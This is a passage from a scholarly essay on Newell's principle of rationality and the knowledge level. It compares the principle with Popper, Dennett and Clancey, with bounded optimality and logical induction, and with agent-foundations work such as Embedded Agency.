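A bank run shows how it can be all three. A historian's model of the situation might include three facts: the bank holds less cash than it owes, it pays whoever comes first, and the depositors have heard that others are withdrawing. These facts contain nearly all the explanation, but they don't imply that anyone will do anything. To explain the queue outside the bank, the historian must also assume that the depositors act on their situation. Popper compared this assumption to the way Newton's laws set a model of the solar system in motion.

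The premise is false because people don't always act adequately. Popper's example is a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. But when an explanation fails, he advises social scientists to keep the principle and blame the model. Everyone already knows that people aren't perfectly rational, so confirming it teaches them little. A historian who discovers that the depositors had never heard the rumour, however, learns something about the bank run. The model is also far easier to test than the principle.

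In Newell's terms, Popper's policy is to revise the ascribed knowledge and goals and keep the principle. Engineers often do the same. If the robot drives through a puddle on its way to the lift, an engineer will check whether the camera detected the sign before considering whether the robot ignored what it knew. This is sensible, but if people always revise something other than the principle, it fails the test that some possible behaviour must be able to contradict it.

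Young and West think that Newell probably had Popper's principle in mind, because the two descriptions seem identical to them. But Popper's agent takes the most adequate action, whereas Newell's may take any action that it knows will lead to its goal. Newell also expected a theory of the symbol level to explain where the principle fails. Popper's method doesn't require such a theory, because the principle is its fixed starting point for building models.

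### Clancey's argument about robots

William Clancey, a researcher on expert systems and cognitive models, applied the observer's view to machines whose workings he could describe. In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (1989), he compares four accounts of where a robot's knowledge is.

In classical AI, the knowledge is in the robot's memory, as a map, a script or a set of planning rules. Rosenschein placed it in the designer's specification instead. He wrote down how the states of a machine should relate to the states of its environment, then derived a circuit from this description, so the robot didn't have to store the description itself. Agre built a program that identifies things by their role in what it is doing, such as the ice cube that will be hit by the one it has just kicked. The program works without a global map, and its knowledge is its ability to maintain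 certain relations with its surroundings.

The fourth answer is that the observer supplies the knowledge. Clancey's example is AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen. Viewers of its drawings see people standing in a garden, with depth and solid shapes. AARON produces this effect by following simple constraints on a flat page, such as finding enough space for the next figure. It never fully plans a line in advance, and it has no photograph-like internal image of the drawing. A viewer who says that AARON knows how to arrange a crowd in three dimensions describes the drawings well, but not the process that produced them. Clancey argues that most cognitive models of his time were descriptions of this kind, and that their builders mistook them for mechanisms inside the agent.

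AARON shows that an accurate description of behaviour can be a poor guide to the mechanism, but not that it always is. Clancey could make the point only because he knew how the program worked internally. If the office robot stores a floor map and its route planner reads it, then "the robot knows the building" describes more than a pattern in its movements.

Clancey also argues more broadly that even a designer's specification means only what someone takes it to mean, and he quotes the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that physics concerns what we can say about nature. But if every description is relative to an observer, then descriptions of voltages are too, and the argument gives no reason to think that an agent's knowledge is less real than its circuits.

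### Newell's replies to Dennett

Newell made much the same argument against Dennett when he answered questions about the knowledge level in the AIList Digest (September 1988), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers. He saw no more reason to say that an observer takes an intentional stance than to say that an engineer takes an "electronic-circuits stance" when she asks someone to consider a circuit. People could talk that way, he wrote, but it put the emphasis in the wrong place.

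In his address, Newell credited Dennett with taking an important step by abandoning an old doctrine that had opened an unbridgeable gap between the mental and the physical. He had little doubt that they were both trying to characterise the same class of systems, and he thought rationality played the same central role in both accounts. But he had reservations because Dennett wrote about intentions without mentioning knowledge, gave no technical analysis of intentions, and did not work out how they reduce to mechanisms. He also objected that Dennett made the levels depend on the observer.

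Newell returned to the relation between the two ideas in *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988), a short commentary on Dennett's book. According to his message to the newsletter, he had by then come to see the knowledge level as "just another systems level", with no special philosophical character. In his retrospective, *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), he restated his claim that the level is real and complained that nobody took it seriously. Andrew Basden, an information-systems researcher who wrote two papers on the theory in 2001, objects that Newell kept repeating the claim without justifying it. That is too harsh, because Newell did argue that each level applies only to a special class of systems, though his argument is incomplete.

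The remark about circuits is a good reply to the view that a description is less real because it needs an observer, but not to Dennett's more specific point that an observer has to assume rationality to work out what an agent believes. An engineer can measure the voltage on a wire without assuming that the circuit works properly, but Newell's definition of knowledge gives an observer no way to measure what an agent knows without assuming that the agent is rational.

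Newell's account also supplies a premise for a regress argument against the observer's view. He holds that only an agent can ascribe knowledge, so the observer must be an agent with knowledge too. If the robot knows things only because an observer says so, then the observer knows things only because a second observer says so, and so on without end. Dennett can avoid this by saying that a system has beliefs if the strategy *would* predict its behavior, whether or not anyone uses it. But then the system's beliefs no longer depend on any actual observer, and Dennett's position is much closer to Newell's than the word "stance" suggests.

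### When two ascriptions predict equally well

Suppose one receptionist says the robot knows which floors are wet and wants to stay dry, while another says it knows where the yellow signs are and wants to avoid them. If the cleaners always put a sign on a wet floor, both receptionists predict every route correctly. Their success therefore doesn't settle whether the robot knows that the lobby is wet.

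Usually someone can easily find out which receptionist is wrong by spilling water without putting out a sign, or by putting a sign on a dry floor. Newell and Dennett could both accept the result. The philosophical dispute matters only if the two ascriptions agree about everything the robot would do, including in situations that nobody has tried. Dennett thinks that in that case there is no further fact about what the robot believes. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he goes further and allows that two interpretations of the same person could differ substantially, even in some of their predictions, with no deeper fact to show which one gives the person's real beliefs. He expects such ties to become rare as systems gain more connections to the world, the way the improved thermostat did.

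Newell's definition gives a realist little basis for disagreeing. Newell counts an ascription as correct if the agent behaves *as if* it had that knowledge and those goals, and he says that what the agent really has is a symbol system. If both receptionists' ascriptions pass this test, both are correct. In 1988 he loosened the definition further by allowing an observer to use a restricted logic, which doesn't credit the agent with everything that follows from what it holds. Two observers who choose different logics could then ascribe different knowledge to the same data structure.

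Newell suggests a stricter test when he describes how programmers talk. If they say that a theorem prover knows the distributive law, they mean that some structure in the program holds the law and helped to select the action. To apply this test, the receptionists could ask an engineer whether the robot's route planner reads a record of wet floors or a record of signs. The engineer might find that one of them is right. But if the robot runs on a neural network that has learned a single internal signal for both signs and puddles, the two descriptions may fit equally well.

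In practice, when two ascriptions tie, a realist has a reason to look inside the machine, because there may be something to discover about what it knows, while a follower of Dennett has a reason only if looking might improve the predictions. If an AI system will soon work in unfamiliar conditions, both have the same reason to look, since an ascription that matches the mechanism is more likely to hold up when signs and puddles no longer go together.

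### Taking the stance towards language models

People readily take the intentional stance towards language models, but they also take it towards almost anything else. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite Heider and Simmel's animation, in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of a few triangles and circles. They also discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users read understanding and empathy into its superficial replies. They treat Dennett's intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. This reading is more cautious than Dennett's own talk of objective patterns supports.

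The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think current models differ from ELIZA in an important way: the impression that ELIZA is a linguistic agent soon disappears in conversation, but with a language model it persists. Freire and colleagues reply first that a model's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and second that even if the model stays consistent, better performance might only strengthen the illusion. By Dennett's criterion, only the first reply counts against the model, because someone who expects a rational partner will make wrong predictions about a model that loses track of the conversation. If predictions based on that expectation kept proving correct under every test, Dennett would see no illusion.

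It would help to know in advance where the stance is likely to work. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose measurements that an observer could use for this, although their own purpose is to diagnose why language-model agents fail. They examine an agent's whole run on a task, including its actions and what it observes after each one. For a system s and a task u, they define a profile of five scores, each between 0 and 1:

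D(s, u) = (C, T, M, A, Mc).

C is context sensitivity, which means responding to relevant changes in the input and ignoring irrelevant ones. T is temporal continuity, which means keeping a coherent picture of the situation over a long run. M is coordination between tools or kinds of input, A is adapting to feedback within a session, and Mc is monitoring and regulating the run as a whole. An evaluator measures these by disturbing the task, for instance by adding a fact that contradicts later inputs or making a tool return an error.

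Upreti and colleagues leave open whether a high-scoring system understands anything, but some of their scores help show whether it is useful to ascribe beliefs and desires to it. A belief helps an observer predict later steps only if it lasts. An agent with a high T score will stand by what it asserts early in a run until new information changes the situation, while one with a low score may contradict itself ten steps later. Similarly, a desire helps with prediction if the agent tries another method when its first one fails. If a search tool returns an error, an agent with a low A score may just repeat the call, which will surprise an observer who assumed it wanted the answer. A low C score means that irrelevant rewording can change what an agent does, so the beliefs an observer ascribes to it may hold for only one version of the question.

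An observer who used the scores this way would decide whether to take the stance separately for each system and kind of task. An agent might be easy to interpret as rational over five steps but impossible to interpret that way over a hundred. This use of the scores still needs to be tested by having people ascribe beliefs and desires to agents with high and low T and A scores and predict what they will do. If the predictions are no better for the high scorers, the scores don't show when the stance is warranted. Upreti and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that agents with equal success rates but different profiles will fail in different ways, and leave testing it to future work.

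### Whether the beliefs are literal

Some philosophers think this caution is unnecessary. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that sophisticated language models literally have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. They reject the reply that a model is "just" a device for predicting words, because a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a higher-level one. Their argument is weakest in its starting observations, because a critic can agree that the output works as an answer for the reader and still deny that the model answered anything in the sense that implies knowledge.

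Freire and colleagues describe several positions that credit the models with less. Yildirim and Paul grant them "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but deny them grounded, conceptual human understanding. Goddu and colleagues reject even this, arguing that language models don't know anything in the human sense and that speaking as if they did is dangerous because it misleads people about the technology's limits. Montemayor argues that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions, since it lacked communicative goals and could not take part in purposeful joint activity. Attah replies that a model may have intentions in a weak sense, because it selects from a system of possible choices.

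Much of this disagreement is about whether a system can learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people and learns to impersonate one of them. It can make small talk, but it fails when a good reply requires connecting words to circumstances it could never observe. Piantadosi and Hill defend language models with the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role in inference, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". A system could learn many such roles from text. Freire and colleagues doubt that this theory fits the models' internal processing, and find no strong evidence that the models have genuine intentionality.

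Newell's principle doesn't require settling this debate, because a critic who denies that a model has human understanding can still ascribe knowledge to it, in Newell's sense, to predict its behaviour. But the warning from Goddu and colleagues also applies to prediction. A user who hears that a model knows some fact will expect it to use that fact wherever a person would. If the model uses the fact in a quiz but not when making a plan, the ascription has misled the user about the model's behaviour, whichever theory of meaning is right.

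Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose treating a model's dialogue as role-play, which raises the question of which agent the observer is interpreting. If a model plays a cautious bank clerk in one conversation and a reckless gambler in the next, the observer would ascribe different goals in each, although the model's weights are the same. While a role lasts, the character's goals may well predict the next reply better than any goal ascribed to the model as a whole. Dennett can accept this, since he asks only which interpretation predicts best. Someone who takes the ascribed beliefs literally also has to say whether they belong to the character or to the model.

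## The case for putting limits on computation into the definition

An observer who follows Newell or Dennett can predict an agent's actions without asking how long the agent needs to think. Critics point out that thinking takes time and memory, so no machine can act on everything its knowledge implies. They want a definition of rational agency that compares a system with the best it could do on its own hardware, rather than with an ideal reasoner.

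### Knowing everything that follows

If an observer is willing to say that an agent knows the statements L₁, …, Lₙ, then in Newell's account the agent's knowledge K is their logical closure, which contains every statement φ that logic can derive from them:

K = {φ : L₁, …, Lₙ ⊢ φ}.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much this includes. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. The theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, which date from the early twentieth century. Under logical closure, anyone who accepted those axioms in 1930 already knew that Fermat was right. A mathematician in 1930 who wanted to prove the theorem would also have known which symbols to write down, and by the principle of rationality she would have written them.

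Logical closure also gives strange results when an agent's information conflicts. Suppose the office robot's floor map lists the corridor as open, but its maintenance schedule lists it as closed. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot knows that every available action will deliver the parcel, including waiting at its dock. Newell was aware of this problem, and added that a finite search may never uncover the contradiction. He mentioned two possible responses, which were to use a logic in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions, or to treat logic as an approximation with a limited scope inside a larger system.

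In the mathematician's case, Newell relies on his general reply that the knowledge level is an approximation and that the theory of the symbol level explains where it fails. He admits that the knowledge level is a poor way to predict what someone will know after a short time with an unfamiliar set of axioms.

This reply works better for prediction than it might seem to, because observers have limits too. Under Newell's rule, an observer who ascribes the knowledge in some structure to an agent ascribes whatever the observer can know from that structure. No observer in 1930 could derive Fermat's Last Theorem, so none would have expected the mathematician to write out a proof. But the rule makes an agent's knowledge depend on the observer's computing power. A weak chess player who watches a strong program will ascribe too little knowledge to it, and a strong program that models a beginner will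 ascribe too much.

The reply is less useful for defining or judging rationality. Newell counts a system as rational to the extent that it approximates the knowledge level. By that measure, the mathematician without a proof falls short, and so does a robot that stores a record of a wet floor but never looks it up. Nobody could reasonably have expected the mathematician to find the proof, but the robot could have checked its record in a fraction of a second. A definition that counts only the robot's failure as a fault has to depend on what each could have worked out in the time available.

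### The cost of thinking

Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, objects that Newell's principle ignores comparisons among goals and among ways of reaching them. He thinks Newell kept the principle simple because it had to describe most AI systems of the time, which also ignored these comparisons. Doyle prefers the economists' standard of choosing whatever has the highest expected utility, and he applies it to reasoning as well as to outward action. By this standard, a system facing a very hard question may do best to answer "I don't know" at once and spend the time on other questions.

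Taken literally, the economists' standard is even more demanding than Newell's. It requires a probability for every contingency and a preference between every pair of outcomes, and it still assumes that the agent believes everything its beliefs imply. But Doyle points out that a choice can be rational without any calculation, if it is in fact the best one. His example is a soldier who dives to the ground at the whistle of a shell. The habit usually does little harm, and a soldier who stops to work out whether the shell is dangerous may die before he finishes.

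Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, introduced the term bounded rationality for what agents with limited information and computing power can achieve. He mainly studied satisficing, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset aspiration level. A satisficing robot would take the first route it found that reached the office by noon. Newell's principle also accepts any action that achieves the goal, but his selected set contains all of these actions from the start, whereas the robot has to search for one, and its aspiration level affects how long the search takes. Russell and Subramanian think Simon's results are useful for describing real decision makers but don't provide a general method for designing rational agents. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

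In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should weigh the time and effort of thinking against the utility it expects to gain. He called perfect rationality "type I" and defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." A chess program, for example, chooses a move by examining positions that might arise later in the game. A type II program examines whichever positions lead it to the best move it could find within its time limit. Russell and Subramanian object that working out which positions to examine can take an enormous amount of computation, and Good's definition allows no time for it. If the program sets aside time for that calculation, it also has to decide how much, which raises the same problem again.

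### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian argue that if AI ever had a theoretical foundation, it was Newell's definition of rationality, which John McCarthy had put forward in an earlier form in 1958. They consider this foundation inadequate because no real system can meet its requirements. In their account, it encouraged researchers to write programs that would find the right action eventually, and then to speed them up by trial and error. They doubt that such programs are good starting points for agents that have to act in time. They distinguish four standards of rationality:

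| Standard | What the agent has to achieve | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action with the highest expected utility at every instant | The best move, with no delay for finding it |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually, the action that was best when it began to deliberate | The best move, perhaps long after its time has run out |
| Metalevel rationality | The best combination of computation and action for each decision | The most useful search within the time limit, with no delay for choosing that search |
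| Bounded optimality | The behaviour of the best program its machine can run | The best expected results of any program on that computer |

Metalevel rationality is an interpretation of Good's type II rationality. Bounded optimality avoids Good's difficulty because it evaluates the whole program, including any part that decides what to think about. If that decision takes too long, the program performs badly and another program does better.

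To define these standards exactly, Russell and Subramanian use an agent function f, which gives the agent's action for every possible history of observations. Let **E** be a set of environments the agent might face, p(E) the probability of each environment E, and V(f, E) the utility of what happens when the agent acts in it. The agent function's expected value is

V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) V(f, E),

and a perfectly rational agent has the function

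f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**),

where argmax picks out the f with the highest value. Nothing here restricts f to behaviour that a machine could produce in time. A bounded-optimal agent on a machine M has the program

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**),

where L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and V(l, M, **E**) is the expected value of running program l on it.

In tournament chess, no program on a personal computer can implement f_opt. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time first. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of these programs must have the best expected score. Some program can therefore always meet the standard of bounded optimality on such a machine.

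### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

In an example from Russell and Subramanian, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the actions they recommend are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average, respectively. A deadline will arrive between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. The agent runs its procedures in a fixed order, and at the deadline it takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. If it has completed none, it gets nothing.

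| Program | Finishing times | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Middle only | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow only | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, middle, slow | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers but is worth only 0.21 by itself, because seven times in ten the deadline arrives before it finishes. Running all three in order is worth 0.25, although the slow procedure contributes nothing because, running last, it can never finish in time. The middle procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so this example doesn't show that a sequence can beat every procedure run alone. It would if the quick procedure's quality were 0.3. Running quick and then middle would then be worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the middle procedure alone would still be worth 0.25.

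Newell's principle handles this example badly. Suppose the agent is a machine that sorts letters by postcode, and a procedure's quality is the probability that it picks the right bin. If the image of the envelope and the machine's stored information are enough to identify the postcode, then under logical closure the sorter knows the right bin as soon as the letter arrives. The principle therefore predicts that it will choose this bin every time, for an expected value of 1, even though no available program averages more than 0.25. If an observer instead treats running a procedure as an action, the principle selects no procedure, because the sorter doesn't know that any of them *will* produce the right bin before the deadline.

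The principle works better when an observer applies it to the sorter's designer. If she wants to install a program with the highest expected value and has calculated the expected values, she knows that "middle only" and "quick, middle, slow" would each achieve her goal, so both go into her selected set. The principle then explains why the sorter has its program, but not why it puts a particular letter in a particular bin.

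Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, where the slower networks read postcodes more accurately. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when letters arrived at less regular intervals, because a fast network had usually produced some answer before the next letter came.

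### Beliefs about what follows

Bounded optimality doesn't specify what a limited agent should believe about claims it has had no time to check. Ordinary probability theory can't settle this, because its laws require an agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it is already certain of. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then in standard logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the claim about π, even if they have never calculated the digit.

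"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, a reasoner sets a price ℙₙ(φ) for a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently computable" means that the strategy's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The classical argument for the laws of probability is stricter, because it requires a rational person's odds to be safe against every betting strategy, however much computation the strategy needs.

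Suppose a reasoner always values a share in a claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, where a share pays a dollar if the claim is true. Only about one in ten of these shares pays out, so a trader can keep selling them to the reasoner and profit without limit. A logical inductor's price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. An observer who ascribed such prices to the mathematician of 1930 could describe her as confident in Fermat's Last Theorem without implying that she had a proof.

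Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions (even about what to think about next), and may take a very long time to reach good probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory establishes no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. An evaluator therefore can't use the theory to check whether an AI system reasons as well as its hardware allows.

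### Learning which advice to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with choices as well as beliefs. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and one that pays 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which is probably infeasible. Newell's principle doesn't help either, because under logical closure the agent already knows the digit. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6.

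Their theory concerns an agent that faces a long series of choices. At each step t the agent picks an option, estimates its reward as eₜ, and receives an actual reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, the average of eₜ − rₜ is no more than zero.
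- It has evidence against any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. Rejecting a hypothesis means estimating less than the hypothesis promises. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the running total of reward minus promise on those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose the agent has to choose repeatedly between a remote binary digit of π and a guaranteed payment xₜ that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly xₜ. Following it always yields that amount, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Other hypotheses always recommend the digit and promise slightly less than ½. If the agent can't predict the digits, these hypotheses earn ½ on average, so the agent's estimates must also rise to at least ½.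 Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high as these estimates. It can achieve this only by taking the digit when xₜ is below ½ and the payment when xₜ is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet both conditions in only slightly more time than the hypotheses need. In their construction, the hypotheses bid in an auction to control each choice. The winner pays the reward it promised and keeps the actual reward, so a hypothesis that repeatedly promises too much runs out of money. They see having this construction as an advantage over bounded optimality, which leaves the designer to find the best program. They also want a theory that works when an agent's environment contains predictions of the agent itself, a central problem in agent foundations.

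The main weakness is that both conditions concern the long run. An agent could lose its first million bets and still satisfy them, so no finite record of its behaviour could show that it fails to meet the definition. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this weakness because they think no theory could specify the best use of a fixed amount of computing on every problem.

Cognitive scientists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a more immediate standard to people, which they call resource-rational analysis. They specify a set H of mental procedures that a person could use, then look for the one with the best expected result after subtracting the cost of using it:

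h* = argmax_{h ∈ H} (E[utility of h's result] − E[cost of running h]).

If every second of thought subtracts 0.05 from a procedure's value, the slow procedure from the earlier example is worth 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, the middle one 0.25 and the quick one 0.10. The slow procedure is now the best, although it was worse than the middle one under an unknown deadline. Resource-rational analysis can show that an apparent bias is an efficient shortcut, but only if researchers have independent evidence about the size of such penalties. If they can set the penalties freely, they can make almost any habit look optimal.

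### Which machine and which task

The most common practical objection to bounded optimality is that the best program is rarely known. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify it for chess on an 8-megabyte computer, and their proofs cover only very simple agents. But they show that an agent can come close to the best program by learning. If it learns procedures whose quality is within ε of the best available and estimates that quality to within ε_q, the program it builds from them is very likely to be within ε + 2ε_q of the optimum. An evaluator can also show that an agent falls short of the best program without knowing what that program is, by finding any better program for the same machine and task.

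A deeper objection is that the standard changes with the hardware. Suppose the machine in the earlier example were twice as fast, so the three procedures took 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. The slow procedure alone would be worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, and the middle one 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A program that runs only the middle procedure is bounded-optimal on the original machine but not on the faster one, although it behaves at least as well there as before. To reduce this dependence, Russell and Subramanian propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well in sufficiently complex environments as any rival on the original machine.

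They also describe a universal program for cases where the designer doesn't know the deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the example, on a machine four times as fast as the original, it produces the slow procedure's answer after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the one from the best program on the original machine. The designer needs faster hardware to make up for not knowing the deadline, and still has to specify which tasks the agent will face and how much each result is worth.

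It isn't obvious what to count as the machine in a language-model agent. An evaluator could count only the chips and compare the agent with every model that could run on them, or count the trained model too and compare only different instructions and tools. An agent that makes the best possible use of a mediocre model could do poorly on the first comparison and well on the second.

Bounded optimality also differs from Newell's principle in that it is relative to a utility function from outside the agent, while Newell's principle is relative to the agent's own goals. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the agent may not represent the utility function at all. Doyle notes that an artificial agent's preferences can differ from its designer's by mistake, by intention, or because the agent changes them with experience. An AI system that skilfully pursued a goal nobody intended could satisfy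 Newell's principle and still be far from bounded-optimal. Conversely, a trivial program might be bounded-optimal because it is the best that a tiny machine can run, so bounded optimality doesn't separate agents from other systems.

A compromise would keep the agent's own goals but limit its knowledge to what it could use before it had to act. Under this definition, the robot would be at fault for ignoring its record of the wet floor, but the mathematician of 1930 would not be for lacking a proof. The observer would need to know roughly how fast the agent can retrieve and combine what it has stored, a detail Newell wanted to leave out of the knowledge level.

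### Pineda's rival principle

Pineda (2020), in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, replaces Newell's principle with one that calls a computing agent rational to the degree that its actions help it survive and improve living conditions for itself and for others in its environment. He says this "opposes" Newell's principle, which he associates with thought as pure symbol manipulation, cut off from perception and action. Much early AI deserves that criticism, but the principle does not, because it specifies no mechanism and applies to a robot with a camera as well as to a theorem prover.

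Pineda also puts a computational condition into his account. He argues that ordinary computers don't make decisions freely, because their programs determine the output in advance. He prefers a form of computing in which an input can have several possible outputs and the machine picks one at random. If input i has μᵢ possible outputs and there are n inputs, he measures the machine's indeterminacy, or entropy, as

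e = (1/n) Σ log₂ μᵢ.

An ordinary program has one output for each input, so its entropy is zero. If every input had four possible outputs, the entropy would be 2. Pineda expects rational behaviour to require moderate entropy, because an agent with too little is rigid and one with too much is erratic. He tested the idea on a memory system for handwritten digits. It recognised digits poorly at very low entropy and well at moderate entropy, but missed more of them at very high entropy.

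An experiment on recognising digits is weak evidence for a theory of rationality. The theory would also exclude most AI systems, since Pineda regards even the pseudo-random numbers that ordinary computers generate as predetermined. He also thinks an action's rationality can be judged only by its consequences. If someone locks the corridor just before the office robot arrives, the robot's choice of route would then count as less rational because of bad luck, whereas under Newell's principle, its rationality depends on what the robot knew when it set off.

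## The principle's place in agent foundations

Agent foundations is research on what agents, goals and good reasoning are, motivated mostly by AI safety. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory contributes to this field. The field's subject is close to Newell's, but no prominent work in it appears to build on his principle by name. Its researchers reached a similar picture of an agent through decision theory, then found problems with that picture, most of which also affect Newell's agent.

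### Two routes to the same agent

Researchers in some other fields still refer to Newell's principle by name. Dietterich used it to classify learning programs, and *Higher-level Knowledge, Rational and Social Levels Constraints of the Common Model* uses it in work on cognitive architectures, program designs meant to capture general features of the mind. Within AI, the rule goes back to John McCarthy's 1958 version. Russell and Subramanian identify it with what philosophers call the practical syllogism: I want the parcel upstairs by noon, the lift will get it there by noon, so I take the lift.

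Newell remarked that McCarthy might claim much of the knowledge level as a refinement of his own position. But they disagreed about the role of logic. Newell considered it a tool for analysing what an agent knows, and thought that the agent itself would often do better with some other representation. When Newell once put this to McCarthy in public, McCarthy "denied it flat out". Some of the best-known model agents in agent foundations are closer to McCarthy's idea, because they choose their actions by proving theorems.

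The other route began outside AI, with expected utility theory, which Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized. Newell cited von Neumann and Morgenstern but chose not to use their approach. Russell did use it, and his textbook with Peter Norvig defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knew. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a legal study that draws on their definition, points out that a language model gives an agent far more "built-in knowledge" than earlier agents had, but doesn't solve the problem of aligning the agent's values.

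The line from McCarthy through Newell to Russell is documented, and Russell knew Newell's definition and argued for replacing it. No comparable record connects Newell to agent foundations. The resemblance between Newell's principle and agent foundations could easily come from their shared background in decision theory and early AI.

### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

Both traditions separate what an agent wants from how well it gets it. In AI safety, this separation is the basis of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency or instrumental rationality. His agent resembles Newell's in that he judges it by whether it achieves its goals in varied situations, not by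 whether its inner process fits anyone's idea of intelligence.

Armstrong also needs a way to tell whether a system has goals, and adopts the informal test that a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream among its goals. The test doesn't require access to the machine's internals, but it seems too broad, since it would also attribute a goal to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped.

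Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must claim that, for some goal, no efficient real-world agent could exist, even if a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources tried to build one. Newell gets a similar result without an argument, because an observer specifies an agent's knowledge K and goals G separately, and the principle applies to any combination of the two. But it may be impossible to build an agent with a given combination, even if the combination is easy to write down.

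Armstrong makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and for goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. Neither difficulty arises for the agent Newell describes, because its knowledge has no size limit and its reasoning takes up no part of the world it acts on.

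### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question these features of the standard picture using two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can think about and alter herself.

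Their mathematical model of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program q that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it could never be part of any of the computable environments it considers.

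"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about. Newell's agent is much more like Alexei. It acts through a body, but Newell leaves the body's complexity out of the knowledge-level description, along with the environment. He points out that other computer levels are limited in the same way. An engineer can describe an airborne computer as registers and transfers between them, but can't describe the aeroplane around it in those terms. This limitation is harmless as long as the computer isn't reasoning about itself.

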